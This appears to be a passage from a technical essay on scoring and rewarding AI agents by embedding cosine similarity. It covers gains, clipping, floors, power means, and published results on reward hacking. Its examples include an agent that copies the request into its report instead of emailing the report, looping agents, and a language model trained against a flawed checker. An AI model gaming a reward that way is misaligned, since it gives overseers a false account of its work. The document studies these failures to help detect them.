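Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, put a gain inside a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Their agents learn tasks such as finding an object in a simulated house or opening an app on a phone. If cₗ is the cosine between the current image and goal l, the probability that the agent has achieved the goal is

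pₗ = exp(cₗ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / τ)

The sum runs over the intended goal and a fixed set of alternatives. As in IntentScore, the temperature τ acts as a gain of 1/τ. The reward is 1 if the probability exceeds a cut-off β and 0 otherwise, and a reward of 1 ends the attempt.

Adding a constant to every cosine does not change the softmax probabilities, because the same factor appears in the numerator and the denominator. Changing the temperature can change them a lot. If the intended goal has a cosine of 0.30 and the only alternative has 0.25, its probability is 0.512 at a temperature of 1 and 0.993 at a temperature of 0.01, so only the second would pass a cut-off of 0.9.

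With only two goals, changing the temperature can't reorder images, since the probability depends only on the difference between the two cosines. With three or more goals, it can:

| Image | Cosine with intended goal | Cosines with alternatives | Probability, τ = 1 | Probability, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.29 and 0.10 | 0.356 | 0.731 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.27 and 0.27 | 0.340 | 0.909 |

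At a low temperature, the probability depends mostly on the closest alternative, which counts against image A. At a high temperature, A benefits from its poor match with the second alternative. The proof that a gain preserves rankings therefore applies to a single cosine, but not to a softmax over several. The result also depends on which alternatives the developer lists.

Raising β reduces false positives but makes the reward miss more real successes. Baumli and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying β on recorded attempts, using encoders of different sizes. Larger encoders, up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave a better trade-off than adjusting the gain or cut-off alone could have achieved.

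### When every score is 1

Multiplying the cosine by a gain g and clipping the result at 1 gives every cosine of at least 1/g the maximum score. This saturation begins at a cosine of 0.4 when g is 2.5 and at 0.8 when g is 1.25.

A multiplier that suits one kind of comparison can push too many scores to the upper limit in another. Image–caption cosines from ViT-B/32 rarely go far above 0.4, so multiplying them by 2.5 and setting an upper limit of 1 would clip few of them. Cosines between two captions from the same encoder are much higher. In one collection Hessel and colleagues used, many are exactly 1 because people had copied the text of their tweet into the image description. If CLIPScore's multiplier of 2.5 and the same upper limit were used to compare an agent's plan with an expert's, any pair of texts with a cosine above 0.4 would get the maximum score.

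The encoder also affects how many scores saturate. A gain of 1.25 would saturate the scores of 17.5% of the sentence pairs in Tacheny's study with one encoder and 84.5% with another.

The rewritten instructions in Frias's audit are the worst case. The cosines of all 71 rewrites, 56 broken and 15 faithful, lay between 0.832 and 0.9997. Multiplying even the lowest by 1.25 gives 1.04, so after clipping, every rewrite would score exactly 1, which a reader would see as perfect agreement with the expert.

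AUROC would make clipping look like an improvement, even though clipping removes every difference between the scores. Before clipping, AUROC was 0.285 on the first collection of rewrites and 0.267 on the second, because broken rewrites tended to score higher than faithful ones. After clipping, every pair is tied, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking, so AUROC rises to 0.5, the value for an uninformative score.

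A smaller gain wouldn't help much here, because it would have to be less than about 1.0003 to keep the highest of these cosines below 1. Subtracting a baseline of 0.8 and dividing by 0.2 would spread the same values from 0.16 to 0.9985, making them easier to tell apart, but the broken rewrites would still tend to rank above the faithful ones.

Some developers create a plateau on purpose. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) trains a model to recognise emotions in video and other media, and part of the reward depends on a cosine converted into three levels: 1 for cosines of 0.7 or above, 0.5 for those from 0.5 up to 0.7, and 0 for those below 0.5. The stated purpose is to make training more stable. Cosines of 0.71 and 0.99 receive the same reward, while a cosine of 0.69 receives half as much. A plateau makes sense if differences above the limit are unrelated to the property of interest,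 which a developer can check on cases with known answers before choosing the limit.

### Clipping before averaging

An agent takes many steps, so developers often score each one and report the average. Suppose they multiply each cosine by 2.5 and clip the result to between 0 and 1. One agent takes two steps with cosines of 0.1 and 0.9, and another takes two steps with cosines of 0.4 and 0.4.

| Agent | Average cosine | Clip each step, then average | Average, then clip |
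|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven: 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Steady: 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The uneven agent has the higher average cosine but the lower average score when the software clips each step. Clipping reduces its good step from 2.25 to 1 and leaves its poor step at 0.25. If the software averages before clipping, the two agents tie.

Clipping each step's score can be reasonable, because it prevents one excellent step from making up for a bad one. An expert who wants no careless steps might prefer the steady agent. But then the upper limit is a judgement about what the expert values, and the developer should choose it for that reason, not just because it was part of a formula meant to make scores readable.

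Raising cosines to a power gives an agent's best steps more influence on its average score, whereas an upper clip limits how much they can contribute. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) trains a small language model with a reward based on the cosine between its output and that of a stronger model. An exponent of at least 1 controls how strongly the reward favours very similar outputs. This preserves the ranking of single outputs with positive cosines, but it may change the ranking of averages. With an exponent of 4, two steps with cosines of 0.1 and 0.9 have an average score of 0.328, while two steps with cosines of 0.6 have an average score of 0.130, even though their average cosine is higher.

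### A puzzling result about means

Park and Zhang (2025), in *AgentRec*, tested several ways of combining cosines. Their software chooses which of eight specialised agents, such as a cooking agent or a maths agent, should handle a user's prompt. In their tests, 1,000 example prompts represented each agent. The software computes the cosine between the new prompt and every example, combines the 1,000 cosines into one score per agent, and picks the agent with the highest score. The chosen method is a power mean:

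Mₚ = ((c₁ᵖ + c₂ᵖ + … + cₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p grows, larger cosines count more, and the result approaches the largest one. The software then takes the logarithm, which doesn't affect the ranking. The middle columns of the table show the methods applied to two invented agents with three examples each. The last column gives the share of 2,000 test prompts that each method sent to the right agent.

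| Method | Cosines 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | Cosines 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | Accuracy in *AgentRec* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine | 0.900 | 0.700 | 32.55% |
| Power mean, p = 200 | 0.895 | 0.700 | 92.2% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.433 | 0.700 | 90.05% |
| Geometric mean | 0.330 | 0.700 | 61.05% |

The highest cosine may have done poorly because, with 1,000 examples per agent, a wrong agent has many chances to match by accident. The same thing happens when a developer scores a plan against too many separate references. A single accidental match affects the arithmetic mean less. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n cosines, may have done worse because it reacts strongly to values close to 0.

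The surprising part is the gap between 32.55% and 92.2%, because a power mean with p = 200 is almost the same as the highest cosine. If the highest of n non-negative cosines is M, the average of the powers is at least Mᵖ/n. The power mean is therefore at least

M × n^(−1/p) = M × 1000^(−1/200) ≈ 0.966 × M

So the two scores never differ by more than about 3.4%. The power mean was right on 1,844 test prompts and the highest cosine on 651. On at least 1,193 prompts, therefore, a wrong agent had or tied for the highest cosine, but the right agent's highest cosine was within about 3.4% of it and its power mean was higher, for instance because it had more close matches.

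This could happen if training packed the embeddings so tightly that every agent had at least one example with a cosine close to the maximum. The figures might also come from different versions of the encoder, or one of them could be wrong. Negative cosines could complicate the calculation, because an even power makes them positive and -0.9 then counts as much as 0.9. Park and Zhang say the power mean works because it emphasises extreme cosines, but using only the highest cosine emphasises them even more. Until someone repeats the comparison with one encoder, the small difference between 90.05% and 92.2% is weak evidence that high powers help.

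### The floor at zero

Clipping the score at a lower limit of 0 removes the distinction between opposition and irrelevance. Agents with cosines of -0.8 and 0 both score 0, although the first may be working against the expert.

With many text encoders, clipping at the lower limit is rare because even opposed texts have positive cosines. The limit matters more for differences between vectors, whose cosines can be negative, and for scores with a baseline.

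*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) combines a baseline, a gain and a floor. It trains a language model with a reward based on the cosine x between its output and a reference text. The reward is 0 if x is at most τ, and otherwise

reward = (x − τ) / (1 − τ)

Here τ is the floor, a minimum similarity that the model has already reached through earlier training. The floor is meant to stop the model from learning from random differences among poor outputs. If τ is 0.6, the gain above the floor is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, the same as in CLIPScore, but a cosine of 0.8 scores 0.5 instead of the 2 it would score in CLIPScore.

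A floor can also turn noise into a positive score. Suppose an agent's steps have nothing to do with the expert's intent, and their cosines follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Without a floor, positive and negative values cancel and the average is 0. With a floor, only the positive values remain, and their contribution to the average is

average of max(0, x) = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.399 × σ

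If an unrelated agent's cosines are normally distributed around zero with σ = 0.1, setting the negative ones to zero raises their mean to about 0.04, and multiplying by 2.5 raises it to about 0.10. Capping the score at 1 hardly changes this mean, because the cap only affects cosines above 0.4, which are more than four standard deviations from zero. An agent with no relation to the expert's intent therefore appears to share it slightly.

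The effect grows with the noise. If σ is 0.2, the average score is about 0.195, so an agent can raise its score just by behaving more erratically. Even an agent whose average cosine with the expert is slightly negative (-0.05, with σ = 0.1) gets an average score of about 0.05. Averaging before clipping largely solves this problem. When σ is 0.1, the average of 100 independent cosines has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the unrelated agent's expected score falls from 0.10 to 0.01.

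### Learning from a clipped reward

Clipping matters more when the score is a reward, because the agent learns from differences between scores. A small rise in the cosine increases the reward by g times as much between the limits, but doesn't change it beyond them. The gradient, the rate at which the reward changes, is 0 there, so an algorithm that follows it has no direction in which to improve.

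Many algorithms for training language models compare several attempts at the same task and make the better ones more likely, without using the gradient of the reward. Saturation stops learning with these algorithms too. Four attempts with cosines of 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 all earn 1 when multiplied by 2.5 and clipped, so none is better than the group's average and the agent learns nothing from them. The agent also learns nothing when all the attempts fall below a floor, so training may never start. Setting the floor near the level the model has already reached, as in the language-expansion method, reduces this risk.

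Clipping the score at an upper limit can be useful. Above a certain cosine, a higher score may reflect only closer imitation of the expert's wording, and the limit removes the incentive for that imitation. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026), for example, uses a clipped BERTScore as one part of its reward.

A different problem arises when the agent receives a reward at every step. If no reward is negative, an extra step can never reduce the total. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes agents that keep collecting positive rewards without trying to complete the task. These agents learn by adversarial imitation, in which the reward is the output of a second network trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. The problem comes from the reward's sign, so it applies equally to a cosine score with negative values clipped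 to 0.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows that even a perfect judge of single actions does not prevent this. Imagine a reward of 1 for every action the expert would take in the current state and 0 for any other. Suppose each later reward is worth 1% less than the one before, a common way to make agents prefer early rewards. An expert who finishes in ten steps earns

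1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.56

An agent that takes one correct action, undoes it and repeats this forever earns a reward on every second step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.25

The looping agent earns more than five times as much and never finishes.

Clipping makes this worse because it turns noise into a positive score. Without discounting, an unrelated agent that averages 0.10 per step collects 20 points over 200 steps, while an expert who finishes in ten perfect steps collects only 10.

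Subtracting a baseline from every step can change how attempts rank only if they differ in length. Ten steps with a cosine of 0.9 add up to 9, and thirty steps with a cosine of 0.4 add up to 12. After subtracting 0.3 from every step, the totals are 6 and 3, so the shorter attempt now scores higher. The developer may want this ranking, but if the baseline is too high, every step lowers the total. The agent can then score higher by ending the attempt early, even by failing.

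*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) limits the total in another way. It compares each step of a failed attempt with the steps of a reference, using a model that reads both texts together instead of a cosine. If the similarity M exceeds a threshold, the step can earn

reward = max(0, M − λ) / (1 − λ)

where λ is a baseline. A step earns this only if it matches a later point in the reference than any step before it, so each reference step can pay out once. Repeating a successful action earns nothing, and an attempt compared with a ten-step reference can't collect more than 10 points however long it lasts. The drawback is that an agent that takes valid steps in a different order loses credit. Baumli and colleagues avoid the accumulation more simply, since their reward of 1 ends the attempt.

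### What to report with the score

Later papers use the name CLIPScore for different calculations, or describe the same calculation differently. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) uses the original formula and correctly gives its range as 0 to 2.5. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says the rescaling limits the score to between 0 and 1, although nothing in its formula caps the score at 1. *Rex* (2025), a paper on image generation, leaves out the factor of 2.5, as *ReCAST* does.

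| Source | What CLIPScore means | Score for a cosine of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Hessel and colleagues | 2.5 × cosine, floor at 0 | 0.75 |
| *Rex* | Cosine, floor at 0 | 0.30 |
| *ReCAST* | Cosine, floor at 0 when used as a reward | 0.30 |

A reader who compared 0.75 from one paper with 0.30 from another would see a large difference where there is none.

A developer needs to publish the raw cosines for readers to interpret an intent score, or at least the distribution of cosines for agents that follow the expert's intent and for agents that don't. The developer should also name the encoder and give the gain, any baseline and both clipping limits. If there are several steps, the developer should state whether the software clips before or after averaging. If the score is used as a reward, the developer should also give the length of the attempts.

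The quickest way to check whether the score still distinguishes between cases is to look at the share of cases at each limit. In the audit, all 71 rewrites were at the upper limit, so the score could not have separated the faithful rewrites from the broken ones. An average score of 1.00, reported alone, would look like complete success. The fuller report would be "raw cosines 0.832 to 0.9997, gain 1.25, limits 0 and 1, 71 of 71 cases at the upper limit".

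## What happens when an agent is trained to raise the score

An intent score that ranks an agent's attempts well before training may rank its later attempts badly once the agent is trained to raise the score. Training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that was too rare to appear in the developer's tests.

### From a cosine to a reward

Klissarov and colleagues give the general procedure for an agent that works from images and a written goal:

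1. A text encoder embeds the goal g once, as a vector u(g) of length 1.
2. The agent acts, and an image encoder embeds a picture of the new state s as w(s), also of length 1.
3. The reward is w(s) · u(g), the cosine between the picture and the goal.
4. A learning algorithm makes actions that lead to more total reward more likely.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, often millions of times. Nothing in this loop checks separately whether the agent achieved the goal.

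In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP this way to teach a simulated humanoid robot poses from single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They did not train CLIP further. For each pose, they took the version of the robot with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, and one of the researchers judged 100 of its attempts. An attempt succeeded if the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

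| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish them. Standing on one leg may be impossible in the simulator because the robot's feet are round.

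The robot's success depended on how the simulator looked and which CLIP model was used as the encoder. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. Rocamonde and colleagues also compared four CLIP models of different sizes. Agreement between the models' rewards and human labels on a fixed set of images improved smoothly with model size, but the robot's success rate was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. The test on fixed images therefore did not show which reward would work in training.

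### Projecting out the background

Part of a picture's embedding is nuisance content, such as the background and the robot's appearance. Rocamonde and colleagues reduce its influence with a second, neutral description, such as "a humanoid robot". They call the method goal-baseline regularisation:

R(s) = 1 − ½‖α × proj(s) + (1 − α) × s − g‖²

Here s, g and b are the embeddings of the picture, the goal and the neutral description, each scaled to length 1. The term proj(s) is the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0, the formula reduces to the plain cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2cos(s, g) for vectors of length 1. At α = 1, only the position along the line matters. If t is 0 at b and 1 at g, then

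t = ½ + (cos(s, g) − cos(s, b)) / (2 × (1 − cos(b, g)))

R(s) = 1 − (1 − t)² × (1 − cos(b, g))

Full correction is thus a relative of the desired-minus-undesired score, with a neutral description in place of an undesired one.

Let b be (1, 0, 0) and the goal g be (0.8, 0.6, 0). A picture of a standing robot has the vector b, so its cosine with the goal is 0.8. A picture of a kneeling robot in an odd setting has the vector (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), where the last entry represents the setting. Its cosine with the goal is only 0.6, so the standing robot gets the higher plain reward. With α = 1, the standing robot still gets 0.8, but the kneeling robot has t = 0.8 and gets 0.992.

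The line between two descriptions may miss part of what matters, so Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as a setting to tune. Most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1. For kneeling, the correction brought the reward closer to human labels, especially with small CLIP models. It also gave a smoother reward in MountainCar, a standard test in which a car must reach the top of a hill. The humanoid results in the table were all produced without the correction (α = 0), so they don't show whether it produces a better robot.

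### Copying the demonstrator's habits

*RoboCLIP* scores a whole attempt instead of single pictures. It samples 32 frames from an attempt of 128 steps, and an encoder trained on videos of people doing everyday tasks embeds them as a single vector, z. The reward is 0 until the last step, when it becomes d · z, where d is the embedding of the expert's video or written description. This is a dot product, not a cosine, so the lengths of the vectors also affect the reward.

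Before any training on the true task reward, robots trained with RoboCLIP did two to three times as well as robots trained with two established imitation methods. All the methods had one demonstration. RoboCLIP computed its reward from video alone, while the established methods also had the exact positions of objects. On harder tasks, the RoboCLIP robots sometimes approached the right object without finishing the task.

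The robots also learned the demonstrator's mannerisms. In one kitchen demonstration, the expert opened a hinged cabinet with a twirl of the wrist. The trained robot copied the twirl but missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. In another demonstration, the robot copied a wide swing of the arm, missed the cabinet on the first pass and had to readjust. If the expert only wanted the door open, the twirl was irrelevant to the intent, but copying it made the videos more similar, so training rewarded it.

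Using several demonstrations worked worse than using one, probably because a blend of their embeddings, like the average of the taxi and train plans, may not match any successful attempt.

The researchers also used the robot's true task reward, which a developer would lack in practice. After a fixed amount of training on similarity, they used that reward to pick the best version of the robot. They acknowledge that without it, a person has to monitor training and decide when to stop.

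### Why training finds errors that testing misses

Suppose software embeds an agent's account of what it did and scores the account by its cosine similarity to the request "Email the report to the client". Before training, the agent sends the report in 70% of attempts and describes this in its own words, which scores 0.80. In 29% it does something unrelated and scores 0.30. In the remaining 1% it sends nothing but copies the request into its account, which scores 0.95.

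On these attempts, the score ranks a successful attempt above a failed one in 29 of 30 comparisons (an AUROC of 0.967), but the highest-scoring option is not the intended one.

A simple model of training multiplies the share of each behaviour by exp(k × score), then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%. A larger k means stronger training.

| Strength of training | Sends the report | Copies the request | Does something unrelated | Average score |
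|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 70% | 1% | 29% | 0.657 |
| k = 10 | 93.7% | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0.808 |
| k = 50 | 3.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 0.944 |

Moderate training helps because it mostly replaces unrelated behaviour with the right behaviour. Further training replaces the right behaviour with copying. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the agent was steadily improving.

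A robot scored on camera images could raise its score by holding its gripper in front of a cup so that the gripper only appears to grasp it. People can also design inputs that score high but lack the intended content.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues. Let J(π) be the average reward of an agent with behaviour π, and J*(π) its average under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of possible behaviours, if the set contains π and π′ with

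J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

The agents at k = 10 and k = 50 in the example are such a pair. The definition depends on the set, so if the software itself wrote the account from a log of sent messages, the agent could not copy the request, and the same cosine might be safe to train on.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measured the effect in a language model whose reward came from a flawed automatic checker instead of a cosine. After training on only 320 responses per run, the share of test responses that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs changed in the same direction. Before training, 56.2% of the responses that the checker accepted were already wrong, so the experiment shows how quickly training makes such responses more common, not how an agent first learns to produce them.

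### Three games with a similarity reward

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested cosine rewards on tasks that take many steps. For Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, they wrote a sequence of instructions leading to a diamond. For Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids traps, they wrote 97 instructions. In the Minigrid task, an agent moves through a grid of rooms and touches objects in a given order. The agents' own goal reward was sparse, meaning they received it only when they reached a goal.

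The researchers added one of two similarity rewards. Pixl2R compares the current instruction with the latest frame, and ELLM- compares it with the changes over a series of frames. Both use CLIP, which the researchers trained further on expert play. They used 80,000 pairs of play and instruction for Crafter and for Minigrid, and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

The cosine adds to the agent's reward at every step until the agent has collected 2 points for an instruction. The software then moves on to the next instruction, whether or not the agent has completed the current one. If 0.4 clears the method's minimum, an incomplete attempt with a steady cosine of 0.4 can earn the full 2 points in five steps.

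Before training any agents, Huang and colleagues altered matching pairs so that the play no longer fulfilled the instruction:

- They reversed the order of the frames, so that a door that had opened now closed.
- They negated the instruction, for example by adding "do not".
- They joined two pairs and swapped the order of the two parts in either the play or the instruction.
- They joined two pairs and cut one part from either the play or the instruction.

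The altered pairs still got high scores in all three games, even though the encoders had been trained on similar pairs as examples of mismatches. The researchers call the first problem state entanglement, because the cosine depends more on shared words and objects than on the resulting state. They call the second composition insensitivity, because the cosine hardly changes when parts are missing or reordered.

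The table shows the trained agents' scores, which combine success rates across instructions, so an agent has to complete many of them consistently to do well. DEIR is an exploration reward that an agent earns for seeing something new, whatever the instruction.

| Reward added to the goal reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
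| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In every game, an agent with a similarity reward did worse than an agent with no added reward, although the differences in Montezuma's Revenge were small. In Minigrid, adding Pixl2R to the exploration reward cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3. The Crafter result is less clear because the fixed instructions were also a handicap. For example, they did not cover what to do when a zombie attacks.

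The agents in Montezuma's Revenge learned to repeat the easiest moves that earned reward, such as walking in a particular direction, instead of making the well-timed jumps the instructions called for. They also earned reward across large parts of the room, even for falling off a cliff. Ordinary testing would not have predicted this. In Crafter, about 98% of the validation pairs that Pixl2R or ELLM- accepted were correct, but those pairs came from recorded play, not from an agent seeking reward.

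### Mistaken rewards and missing rewards

A false negative is the opposite of a false positive: the agent does what the instruction asks and gets no reward. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm. Their theoretical argument has four steps:

1. Let V*(s) be the reward that the best possible agent can expect from state s. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, and each step of delay multiplies it by γ, then V*(s) is γ to the power of the number of steps left.
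2. The similarity reward implies an estimate h(s) of this value. A false positive makes the goal look closer than it is. If the estimate assumes ten steps when 20 remain and γ is 0.95, h is 0.599 and V* is 0.358.
3. A theorem by Cheng and colleagues splits the gap between the best agent and the trained one into two parts. One comes from imperfect learning, and the other, the bias, comes from the estimate. The bias is at most a constant times B₁ + B₂. B₁ adds up V* − h over the states that the best agent visits. B₂ adds up h − Ṽ* over the states that the trained agent visits, where Ṽ* is the best value obtainable under the modified rewards.
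4. Call h pessimistic if, in every state, some action's immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state is at least h. Then B₂ cannot be positive, and B₁ alone limits the bias. One overestimate can break this condition. B₂ may then grow, because the agent seeks out states with a high h and so meets more of the overestimates.

Training rewards high scores, so it pushes the agent toward false positives but not toward false negatives. This makes false positives a bigger problem than a fixed test would suggest.

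The argument has several gaps. It compares upper limits on the bias, and a higher limit does not prove that an agent learns more slowly. False negatives also do harm, since a lower h increases B₁. One of the paper's formulas fits badly with the argument. It defines h as V* multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, so h could never overestimate V*. The proof also assumes that the agent fulfills an instruction by reaching a definite state of the world, which is true of "grab the key" but not of "carry the glass carefully".

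Two experiments test the claim directly, using rewards computed from the game's internal data instead of an encoder. In the first, some agents were trained with a given percentage of the correct rewards removed. Others received all the correct rewards, plus a one-off reward of 0.1 in the same percentage of locations on the map. The agents with these false positives did worse. But the comparison is biased towards this result, because a map has many more locations than subgoals. On a map with 1,000 locations and ten subgoals, 10% would mean one missing reward and 100 mistaken ones.

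The second experiment used Montezuma's Revenge and a different exploration reward, called RND. The last column shows the reward summed over training, so a higher number means the agent learned faster.

| Reward added to the goal reward | Reached the exit | Total over training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | All runs failed |
| RND | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect instruction rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
| RND and perfect instruction rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
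| RND and small rewards for coming near a target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| RND and instruction rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

When the software ignored the order of the instructions, the agent kept pursuing the last one, which was to walk left to the door. It could not leave without the key, and even the exploration reward did not make it go elsewhere. Completing every instruction would still have earned the most, so the highest-scoring behaviour was the intended one, but the agent got stuck before finding it.

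Huang and colleagues treat the agent trained with RND alone as the extreme case of false negatives, because it gets no instruction rewards. On that reading, missing every instruction reward did less harm than receiving mistaken ones. But an agent with neither RND nor instruction rewards never reached the exit, so missing rewards do little harm only if something else makes the agent explore.

The researchers accept that their tasks may exaggerate the harm of false positives, since they involve long sequences and almost no other feedback, and that rewarding partly correct attempts sometimes helps an agent explore. False negatives could also be more harmful than false positives where an agent can easily abandon a mistaken reward but struggles to find a correct one.

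### The BiMI repair

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI, short for binary mutual information. It replaces the running total of cosines with a single payment:

reward = max(D − p, 0)

D is 1 if the similarity reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of steps at which D was 1 for this instruction in the previous round of training. If D was 1 at 5% of steps, the reward for a match is 0.95. If D was 1 at 60% of steps, the reward is only 0.40, because such frequent matches are probably caused by unrelated behaviour. After giving one reward, the software moves to the next instruction.

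The threshold is based on pairs known to match and is meant to accept at least 90% of them. Read literally, the published procedure sets it at the 90th percentile of their similarities, so only about 10% of the pairs would reach it. The reported detection rates of roughly 95% to 98% fit the stated aim better than this reading, so a developer should check this step before copying it.

The next table shows the scores with D alone, with the full formula, and with the full formula plus the exploration reward.

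| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R, D alone | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, D alone | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

On average over the three games, BiMI improved on the original similarity rewards by 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-. Most of the improvement came from Minigrid, where Pixl2R's score tripled. In Crafter, subtracting p lowered the score, because the player has to drink and eat repeatedly to survive and the formula penalizes repetition.

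DEIR alone, a stricter comparison, scored 0.174, 55.5 and 19.7. Adding BiMI to it raised the score by more than half in Montezuma's Revenge, made almost no difference in Minigrid and lowered the score by at least a third in Crafter. The repair removes much of the damage that the cosine did, but having a similarity reward clearly helped in only one of the three games.

### A similarity reward as an addition

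Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, report better results with a cosine on robot tasks. Their score for a picture s is

Φ(s) = 0.7 × cos(s, g) − 0.3 × cos(s, s₀)

where g is the goal text and s₀ is the picture at the start. The second term penalises a scene that still looks as it did at the beginning.

The first test of the score used six recorded robot episodes from five tasks, with pictures taken at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The score rose by more than a small minimum in 13 of the 18 steps between pictures (72%). It was higher at the end than at the start in all six episodes, but it rose at every step in only two. A random score with an even chance of rising at each step would rise in 13 or more about 5% of the time, so the result is encouraging, but the test is small. The score did best when a large object moved, such as an opening drawer. In the peg-insertion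 task, the peg covers only about seven pixels of the picture that CLIP receives.

The alternative they tested has a second model describe the picture, then embeds the description. The best versions managed 12 of 18 steps, one fewer than CLIP, and took about 2 seconds per picture instead of 5 milliseconds. When the goal was phrased as a command, such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", the describing model repeated the goal's wording before the robot had done anything, which inflated the similarity. The researchers therefore wrote goals as end states, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". This is the same copying error as in the email example, except that the measuring software made it instead of the agent.

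In their main robot experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained ANYmal-C, a simulated four-legged robot, to walk to a target. They added their reward to one that engineers had written by hand. Over 2 million training steps, the robot succeeded more often and learned more steadily than with the handwritten reward alone. Doubling or halving the weight of the added reward gave worse overall results.

The full reward also contains a completion bonus, which an S-shaped function switches on as Φ approaches 0.7. With the recommended settings, this bonus can hardly contribute. Hessel and colleagues found that cosines from the same version of CLIP are mostly between 0 and 0.4. If the cosines are in that range and the picture has a positive cosine with the starting picture, Φ stays below 0.28 and the function gives less than 1.5% of the full bonus. Any benefit at these settings must therefore come from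 the rest of the reward.

The penalty also rewards the robot for changing the scene in any way. Knocking over a box could lower the similarity to the starting picture by 0.10 and add 0.03 to the score, more than the 0.021 for raising the similarity to the goal by 0.03. ANYmal-C also had a handwritten reward to keep it on course, but the agents in Montezuma's Revenge had almost no reward besides the similarity score until they reached a goal. The humanoid's tasks were also favourable because a robot that convincingly looks as if it is kneeling is kneeling. If the camera can't show a task's result, a robot can look as if it has finished when it hasn't.

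### Language models trained towards a reference answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* describes the language-expansion method discussed earlier, which was used to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. The model first learned to produce usable Tibetan by imitating 5,000 reference answers. It then wrote eight answers to each further prompt, and training favoured those whose embeddings were closest to that of the reference answer.

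The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each answer an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it. According to *Multi-Reward Hacking*, the advantage is

A = (r − r̄) / d

where r is the answer's reward, r̄ the group's average and d its standard deviation. If three answers have a reward of 0.80 and a fourth has 0.81, their advantages are -0.58 and 1.73. They would be the same if the rewards were 0.20 and 0.80. Once all the answers are good, small differences in wording therefore affect training as strongly as large differences in meaning did before. A variant called Dr.GRPO avoids this by not dividing by d.

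In translation, training a model on cosine similarity raised its average cosine from 0.559 to 0.716. BLEU-4, which counts short word sequences shared with the reference, rose from 0.395 to 0.452. The BLEU-4 result is more informative because the model was not rewarded for raising that score.

Plain imitation on the same data produced a higher cosine than the cosine reward did, at 0.828, with a BLEU-4 of 0.601. The model trained on the cosine reward did better on a Chinese reading test, averaging 46.97 against the imitating model's 41.82, which suggests that it forgot less. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, preferred the imitating model's translations in 59.2% of cases and the cosine-trained model's in 33.5%. For headlines, where many different answers are acceptable, it preferred the cosine-trained model's by 51.2% to 35.1%.

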